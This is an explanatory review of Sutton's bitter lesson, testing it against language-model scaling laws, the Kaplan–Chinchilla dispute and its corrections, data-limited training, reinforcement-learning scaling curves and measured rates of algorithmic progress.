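# Empirical evidence for the bitter lesson: scaling laws and measured algorithmic progress

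## What the bitter lesson claims and how it can be tested

The bitter lesson is a thesis about the history of artificial intelligence, which holds that general methods able to use more computation beat, in the long run, methods that rely on human knowledge of a particular problem. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), set it out in a short essay in 2019. Many people have since taken the essay as a reason to build larger language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

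Sutton supported the bitter lesson with examples. Researchers have since fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources that go into it, and have estimated how much less computation newer methods need for the same result. These results can test the lesson only if it makes claims they could contradict. As originally worded, it mostly does not, so it first has to be restated as testable claims.

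### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019) notes in *The Bitter Lesson* that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. He argues that most researchers have worked as if the supply were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and researchers whose methods can use it then get better results than those whose methods can't.

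Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations before each move. The result dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, except that programs also learned to estimate which side was winning by playing against themselves, without a human telling them what a good position looks like.

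Speech recognition followed the same pattern earlier. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which infer a sequence of unseen states (here, speech sounds) from statistics of the recording. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later outperformed them with less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges, cylinders and other hand-chosen features. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced those programs.

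According to Sutton, the winning methods rely on search and learning, the two techniques that seem to scale without limit. Both benefit from extra computation because a faster machine can search more positions or learn from more games, whereas a hand-written rule about where to put a rook is no better on a fast machine than on a slow one. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice because work on one takes time from the other, researchers grow attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

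### Three claims that data could contradict

How would anyone find out that this is wrong? *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, describes the wider debate over scale and structure as mostly *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026)|

 a matter of assertion and isolated demonstrations, and Sutton's own argument as historical. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen objects that "ultimately" could mean five years, or 20, or 100, and so gives no guidance to anyone choosing a method now. "General" is no firmer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), points out that the networks behind the successes in image labelling have a front end that people designed to recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame. On his view human ingenuity has moved to another place in the system and has not gone away.

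Sutton himself treats the lesson as an empirical matter. Interviewed in 2025 by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he called it an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70. Taken that way, the essay yields three claims:

1. Growth in compute accounts for most long-run gains in performance. Evidence that most of the gain came from elsewhere would count against this.
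2. General methods gain more from added compute than methods with built-in knowledge do. A knowledge-based method that improved just as fast as compute grew would be a counterexample.
3. Built-in knowledge helps early and later stalls. A head start that survived at the largest scales would contradict this.

Hyung Won Chung, then at OpenAI, sketched the second and third claims in a *Stanford CS25* lecture as curves of performance against compute. The method with more structure starts higher but flattens out. The method with less structure starts lower and overtakes it, and a third with even less structure overtakes both much later. The most general method is therefore the wrong choice for anyone without enough compute to reach the crossing point. Chung drew these curves as illustrations and did not plot measured data, but a test can measure the same relationship by tracking how each method's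 performance changes with compute.

The curves also show how long "the long run" is. Chung estimates that the same money buys roughly ten times more compute every five years. If two curves cross at 100 times today's compute budget, a laboratory with constant spending will reach that point in about ten years, and one with growing spending will reach it sooner. If the curves do not cross within any foreseeable budget, the lesson has no practical force in that domain, even if it ultimately holds.

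To test whether more general methods work better, researchers can compare a method with and without one specific assumption about the domain. They don't need to classify whole systems as general or special. A method also isn't knowledge-based just because its task is narrow. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson for this reason. It argues that designers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but that the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

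### Compute, loss and the slope of a curve

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Its training data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Loss is the model's average prediction error on text, so lower is better. Only part of the loss is removable, because no one can fully predict what a writer will put next.

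An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model that makes it favour some solutions before it sees data. Convolution, the design Brooks has in mind, applies the same small filter across a whole image, so what the network learns about a cat in one corner also works in the others. This builds in human knowledge about images, but it is a far weaker assumption than a list of the features that make up a cat. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution.

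Scaling laws are usually power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. If removable loss is proportional to C<sup>-0.05</sup>, where C is training compute, then every tenfold increase in compute cuts removable loss by about 11%. The 0.05 is called the scaling exponent. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and a larger exponent makes the line fall more steeply.

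A new method can improve on an old one by shifting the line down without changing its slope, or by making the line steeper. Suppose method A has removable loss C<sup>-0.05</sup> and method B has C<sup>-0.06</sup>, where C is a multiple of the compute at which the two lines meet. To match B at compute C, method A needs compute C<sup>1.2</sup>, because (C<sup>1.2</sup>)<sup>-0.05</sup> = C<sup>-0.06</sup>. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one, so B's gain over A is C<sup>1.2</sup>/C, or C<sup>0.2</sup>. The table compares B with a version of A that uses compute ten times as efficiently at every scale.

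| Compute C | Loss, method A | Loss, A with a tenfold shift | Loss, method B | Gain from the shift | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 10× | 1× |
| 10<sup>5</sup> | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10× | 10× |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 10× | 100× |

An experimenter who tested the two improvements only at C = 10<sup>5</sup> would report a tenfold gain for each. They would miss that B is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its gain grows with compute, which is the difference that matters to Sutton. At smaller scales B is worse than A, so a general method can look like a mistake in a small experiment. But A never stalls in this example, even as it falls further behind B at larger scales, so a difference in slope supports the second claim without establishing the third.

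### Why better algorithms do not refute the lesson

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A large fall does not necessarily show that ideas matter more than computation, contrary to Sutton, because search and learning are themselves algorithms that people had to invent and make work at scale. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the field does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. The relevant question is whether an improvement adds domain knowledge or makes more compute usable.

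Deep Blue combined search with expert knowledge. It searched about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but Nielsen notes that it judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn of its own side, if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Learning by self-play uses no such advice, and more compute provides more games to learn from. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid and guesses that a self-taught program would have lost to it badly in 1997. If he is right, the case fits the third claim fairly well, because expert knowledge gave an advantage with the compute available then, and self-taught programs overtook it later.

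The lesson risks becoming impossible to refute, because a defender can describe almost any successful idea as a way of using compute. Two safeguards are to check whether a change adds domain knowledge and to measure its effect at several scales. A gain that grows with compute fits Sutton's account if the change adds no domain knowledge, but would be evidence against it if domain knowledge produced the gain. A constant gain is less conclusive, because expert knowledge and a more efficient general algorithm can both produce one.

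### A test across five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tested something close to the first claim. They collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. They measured compute's contribution by R², the fraction of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

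| Field | Effect of 10× computing power | Data points | Share credited to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | +242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | +246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error falls by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 18 to 22 | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | +6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | +43 percentage points in drilling success | 33 | 85% |

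Elo is a rating scale for players, and a lead of 242 points means an expected score of about 80%. Across the fields, compute must grow exponentially for performance to rise linearly. The evidence is thinner in some rows than others. Only five of around 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate compute. The oil figure covers one company and is a share of what remained after Thompson and colleagues removed the trend over time to allow for the easy wells running out.

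R² is weak evidence of how much compute contributed to progress. If programmers added the same number of Elo points every year through better ideas alone, while computers grew faster at a steady rate but contributed nothing, performance would still rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and R² would be close to 100%. Thompson and colleagues reply that compute's effect is known from experiments, such as weather forecasters testing whether a longer run gives a better forecast before they ask for a faster machine. This is good evidence that compute helps, but much weaker evidence of how large its share is. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they count the algorithm changes needed to use the compute as part of compute's share.

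The chess result can be checked against outside evidence. When Deep Blue's designers planned their hardware, they expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, slightly below the fitted line's 242. But Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 processor, which is hard to reconcile with only 12% for everything other than compute. In Go, better algorithms and more compute arrived together. Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses what to examine by sampling possible continuations, greatly improved programs from 2006, and in 2008 MoGo's developers ran their program on supercomputers. Sutton could fairly count this as support for the bitter lesson, since the new idea was a better form of search, but a regression cannot determine how much of the improvement to credit to each cause.

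Weather prediction and oil exploration support the claim that compute drives long-run gains, but they count against the claim that methods with built-in knowledge stall. Forecasters use supercomputers to solve physics equations for the atmosphere, and oil companies use them to solve wave equations for the ground. These programs contain a lot of domain knowledge, and they have kept improving with compute for decades. None of the five regressions compares a general method with a knowledge-based one as compute grows, so the study does not test the second and third claims. It also measures the computing power of the machines or programs in use, which in chess and weather prediction is not training compute.

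Language models offer better data on training compute, but they make it harder to say what counts as building in human knowledge. Sutton told Patel that they clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of a method that relies on human knowledge losing to a more general one.

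The computer scientist Anna Rogers (2026) concludes in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that models of human knowledge will always depend on that knowledge. A game program can generate its own data, but facts and patterns of language have to keep coming from people. Sutton's essay, however, is about knowledge that researchers build into a system, and language models have little of that kind. Experiments on models trained on human text can therefore test whether designers need to build in knowledge of language, but they cannot show that computation would have been enough without the text.

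## Scaling laws: how performance changes with compute

Researchers can train one language model design hundreds of times at different sizes and record the loss of each run. This isolates the effect of compute far better than historical records of chess or oil exploration do, because the researchers control the compute and hold the method fixed.

### Loss as a power of compute

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets had from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law as model size, dataset size or compute increased, provided the other two were not limiting performance.

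| Resource | Scaling exponent | Effect on loss of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | −16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | −20% |
| Training compute | 0.050 | −11% |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much compute. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of levelling off.

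The shape of the network had little effect on loss. Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and loss moved by only a few percent. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But under the compute law, tenfold compute lowers loss by only 11%, so a 3% reduction takes about 1.8 times as much compute.

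The type of architecture mattered more. An LSTM, an older design, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its window (here 1,024 tokens). LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the window as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Neither design has grammar or vocabulary built in, but the LSTM has a stronger inductive bias, the assumption that a running summary is enough, and it did worse where that assumption was most limiting. This fits Sutton's view of general methods, but the comparison matched models by number of parameters, not by compute.

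### Splitting a budget between parameters and data

Training a model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and training uses another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed compute budget, a laboratory can therefore train a larger model only by using less data.

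Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Laboratories followed this pattern for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer from over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the compute-optimal split in three ways:

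- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best model size grew as C<sup>0.50</sup>.
- They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss plotted against size formed a valley, because small models lacked capacity and large ones saw too little data. The bottom of the valley moved as C<sup>0.49</sup>.
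- They fitted one formula to all the final losses, which gave C<sup>0.46</sup>.

All three imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. The gap between this and the scaling implied by Kaplan and colleagues' exponents widens as compute grows. For a thousandfold increase in compute, their exponents give about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens, whereas equal scaling gives about 32 times each.

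The formula is L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. If α and β are equal, it is best to scale N and D in equal proportion.

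The original fit contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them, and the original paper had also rounded the constants too coarsely. The stated uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. At large scale, the corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods, whereas the faulty constants implied about 70.

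Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The loss terms in the table come from the formula with the corrected constants. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
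| Irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.132 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| Measured MMLU score | 67.6% | 60.0% |

Gopher's extra parameters did not make up for its shortage of training data. Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The comparison does not fully isolate the effects of model size and data, because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. It also covers only one pair of models, with no tests at intermediate scales.

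### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and researchers usually lower it gradually over a run, which improves the model. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model, so when they measured the loss partway through a run, most of that improvement had yet to happen. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

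The explanation was plausible but mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the older result and then removed its suspected flaws one by one, over more than 900 training runs (*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, 2024). Their table starts with an exponent well above 0.73 because they began from Kaplan and colleagues' direct fit, which gave 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text processed in each step.

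| Setup | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted so long in the original setup that the best small models would have finished training before it ended. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, closed little of the gap, and the final setup reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate.

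Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used algebra to explain most of the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into numbers. This table is a negligible part of a large model, but about half of one with 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song left the same parameters out of Hoffmann's law and considered the same small models, they obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's published 0.73. The two accounts differ on how much other factors mattered, but both support scaling parameters and data equally.

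All of these flaws hurt small models most. A flaw that shrinks with scale can make a method seem to improve faster with compute than it does. A comparison between a general method and a knowledge-based one may therefore favor whichever was run worse on small budgets, unless both are tuned properly at every model size.

### The laws as evidence for the lesson

Loss falls steadily with compute, but the measured rate depends on how researchers treat irreducible loss, the floor that more compute cannot lower. Kaplan and colleagues fitted total loss with no floor. With a floor, Pearce and Song derive a compute exponent of 0.155 to 0.178 from Hoffmann's formula, and Porian and colleagues measured about 0.1. If total loss is 3.0 and the floor is 1.8, then at an exponent of 0.178, ten times the compute cuts the removable loss from 1.2 to 0.8. That is a third of the removable loss but only 13% of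 the total. The fits with and without a floor nearly agree over this tenfold increase, but they diverge over larger ones. With the floor, halving the removable loss takes about 50 times the compute, while halving the total is impossible because 1.5 is below the floor. The million-fold figure is therefore best read as a description of the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recognized that its compute trend must eventually break down. Under its recommended split of compute between model size and training data, data grows so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The paper estimated that the two laws conflict at around 10<sup>4</sup> petaflop/s-days, or roughly 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla's training compute, at 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, was already close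 to that point.

The larger limitation for the bitter lesson is that both studies compared only versions of one general method. Neither trained a model with built-in knowledge of grammar or meaning, so the results leave open whether the general method improves faster with compute than such alternatives. The scaling laws show that a general method keeps improving as compute grows, which Sutton's argument requires. They do not measure how much past progress came from compute and how much from ideas.

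Loss is also a poor guide to how useful a model is. Chinchilla and Gopher differ by less than 0.03 in loss under the corrected formula, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. Its unprompted text, however, was no less toxic than Gopher's. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability.

Chinchilla refutes the simplest version of the bitter lesson, that more compute is enough. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 1.5 times as much training compute by the 6ND rule, but scored lower on three of the four common-sense benchmarks used to test both models. But Chinchilla's advantage came from a better division of compute between model size and data, not from built-in knowledge of language, so it doesn't support adding such knowledge.

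### When data runs short

These laws assume that every training token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, and compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. Developers also train small models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, partly because small models cost less to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) puts the median for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters at 1,040 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

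The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, which found that a few passes are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, but that the returns then fall sharply. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that the limit also depends on the model. They replaced D in Hoffmann's formula with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η, normally between 0 and 1, is the value of each such token relative to a fresh one.

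As D′ grows, η falls so fast that the total benefit reaches a ceiling, which is lower for larger models. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted formula implies that repeating the data endlessly helps at most as much as adding fresh text equal to about four times the original dataset for a model with 600 million parameters, and about twice the original dataset for one with 3 billion. The 3-billion figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 600 million parameters. The same extrapolation implies that a common rule of thumb, that four passes are safe, holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained near Chinchilla's ratio.

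Repeating data can even do harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to Hoffmann's formula. A model overfits when it fits its training text so closely that it gets worse on new text, and larger models overfit sooner. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that adding the formula's terms for model size and data is wrong when data is scarce, because the effects of the two interact. Huang and colleagues also found that adding the two terms left about three times the error of a law in which the scarcer resource dominates. When data is scarce, using more compute to train a bigger model improves performance little.

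Better training methods recover some of the benefit. Strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, removed about 70% of the overfitting in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. Xu and colleagues hid random parts of the input during training and estimated that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how low loss can go with fixed data and unlimited compute. Its best recipe combines repetition, stronger regularization (restraints on overfitting such as weight decay), larger models and ensembles, which pool the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, this recipe matched the best loss the baseline could achieve with 5.17 times as much data. These general methods use spare compute to learn more from limited text without adding knowledge of language, which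 is the kind of progress Sutton's argument favours.

Latent feedback, a network redesign by Huang and colleagues, gives a more direct test against plain scale. It feeds the top layer's output for each token into the input for the next. At a fixed model size, this saved up to 48% of the compute. But each token takes about 1.2 times as much compute to train on, and the fitted law gives a lower loss in every comparison if the same compute goes into a slightly larger ordinary Transformer. The redesign is useful when a model must be small and cheap to run, but scaling up the plain design works better for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute and data.

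### Ceilings and speed in reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to measure how this stage scales. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the researchers tracked the share it solved of 1,000 problems not used in training.

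That share cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve in place of a power law:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

R<sub>0</sub> is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A design choice can therefore raise the ceiling, or only help the model approach it with less compute. Khatri and colleagues changed one choice at a time to find out which effect each one had.

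| Design choice | Main effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Choice of loss function | Ceiling | Two newer functions clearly beat a common one |
| Larger batches | Ceiling | Slower at first, better later |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens, up from 14,000) | Ceiling | Slower at first, better later |
| Larger model | Ceiling | Passed the smaller model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute |
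| Generating new answers while training continues | Speed | Chips spent less time idle |
| Averaging and normalization of rewards, choice of problems | Mostly speed | Little change in the ceiling |

Training runs with small batches and short answers start ahead but fall behind as compute grows, as in Chung's crossing curves. Khatri and colleagues present this finding under the words "Embracing the Bitter Lesson". It supports Sutton's warning that results from small compute budgets mislead, but not his claim about human knowledge, because none of the losing options contained more mathematical knowledge than the winning ones.

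The distinction between ceiling and speed is also less firm than the table suggests. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then reverted them one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. More precise arithmetic had added 0.09 on its own, but it made little difference to the same model within the full recipe, though it still helped a larger one. The survey *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) likewise lists loss functions and numerical precision among the choices that mainly affect speed. It attributes changes in the ceiling to the data, the quality of the answer checker, the architecture and the amount of context.

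In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted performance at 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that such forecasts are similarly reliable in mathematics, up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but that results vary more in coding and planning. The plateau appears only late in training, at more compute than most budgets allow, and before then a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the curve. A ceiling estimated from a short run is therefore much less certain than a forecast of performance at twice the compute.

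## Measured algorithmic progress and its share beside compute

Scaling laws apply to a fixed method, so testing Sutton's first claim, that compute accounts for most long-run gains, also requires measuring algorithmic progress. Dividing the credit between compute and methods is even harder than measuring that progress.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

AlexNet is the neural network that started the current wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. Its five top-ranked labels included the correct one for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later networks until they matched that score. They calculated the compute each network needed by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes over it.

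| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the FLOP per pass, so it used 44 times less compute. Over the same seven years, Moore's law made hardware about 11 times more efficient. GoogLeNet used more FLOP per pass than AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer passes that its total compute was still lower.

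The 44× figure depends on some incidental choices. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured reduction in compute would have been 30×. The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. Under the usual schedule, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet. This often increased the measured reduction by a factor of two to four but hardly changed final accuracy.

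The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on a network's first guess halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. An early network might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a modern score, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains, so almost all progress looks algorithmic when the target is hard enough.

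Hernandez and Brown attribute the saving mainly to sparser connections, two techniques that make deep networks easier to train, automated search for network designs, and better-chosen network sizes. They did not isolate each contribution, but they describe these changes as "relatively task-agnostic". None of the changes builds in knowledge of what particular objects look like, and automated search is itself a way of using compute. The networks in the table all use convolution, as AlexNet did, so the 44× saving does not measure the value of that built-in assumption.

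Hernandez and Brown also estimated how much effective compute, which reflects both the amount of compute and how efficiently it is used, grew in the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency 25-fold, for a combined increase of 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, compute accounts for about 80% of the increase. The estimate is speculative because it applies an efficiency gain measured on small image networks to the largest game-playing and language systems. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low, partly because machine translation had become 61 times more efficient in three years.

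### Adding time to a scaling law

Retraining old models is expensive, so researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, and their co-authors used published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They then added a time factor to two terms of Hoffmann's formula:

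L = E + (A/N<sup>α</sup>)e<sup>−at</sup> + (B/D<sup>β</sup>)e<sup>−bt</sup>

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which the two kinds of removable loss shrink when model size and data stay fixed. A model trained t years after that date performs as if it had e<sup>at/α</sup> times as many parameters and e<sup>bt/β</sup> times as many tokens. Multiplying these factors gives the gain in effective compute.

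On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The 95% confidence interval in the first preprint was 5 to 14 months. The version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, even though its confidence level is only 90%. This is equivalent to a gain of between 1.5× and 64× a year.

Extrapolating the central rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Compute therefore accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to compute and 5–40% to algorithms.

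"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the Transformer's introduction was equivalent to multiplying compute by 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), compared with 7.2 in the preprint. Adopting Chinchilla's split between parameters and data was equivalent to another 2× to 4× increase in compute at the scale of the largest models.

The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000× in their data. Their method also counts better training data as algorithmic progress. Developers adopted new methods while increasing compute, so their dataset contains few cases in which one changed without the other.

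### Faster estimates and a source of bias

Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They estimated the effect of compute alone by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation shares a training recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data, for an estimate of about 6× a year. The estimate ranged from 4× when they used Llama 2 to 20× when they used Llama 3.1.

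Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he fitted a line through the models that each reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16× a year on the median line, and 60× a year on an average weighted by his own judgement of each level. "Catch-up" means matching a level already reached, which may be easier than reaching a new one.

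Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter in February 2026. His best guess is that algorithmic progress is 10× a year, including gains from training after the text-prediction stage.

| Estimate | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *Rosetta Stone*, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, overall guess, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
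| Anson Ho, best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are statistical intervals and others are personal judgements. Fitting a trend to only a few models can also give absurd results. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, training efficiency would increase by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million.

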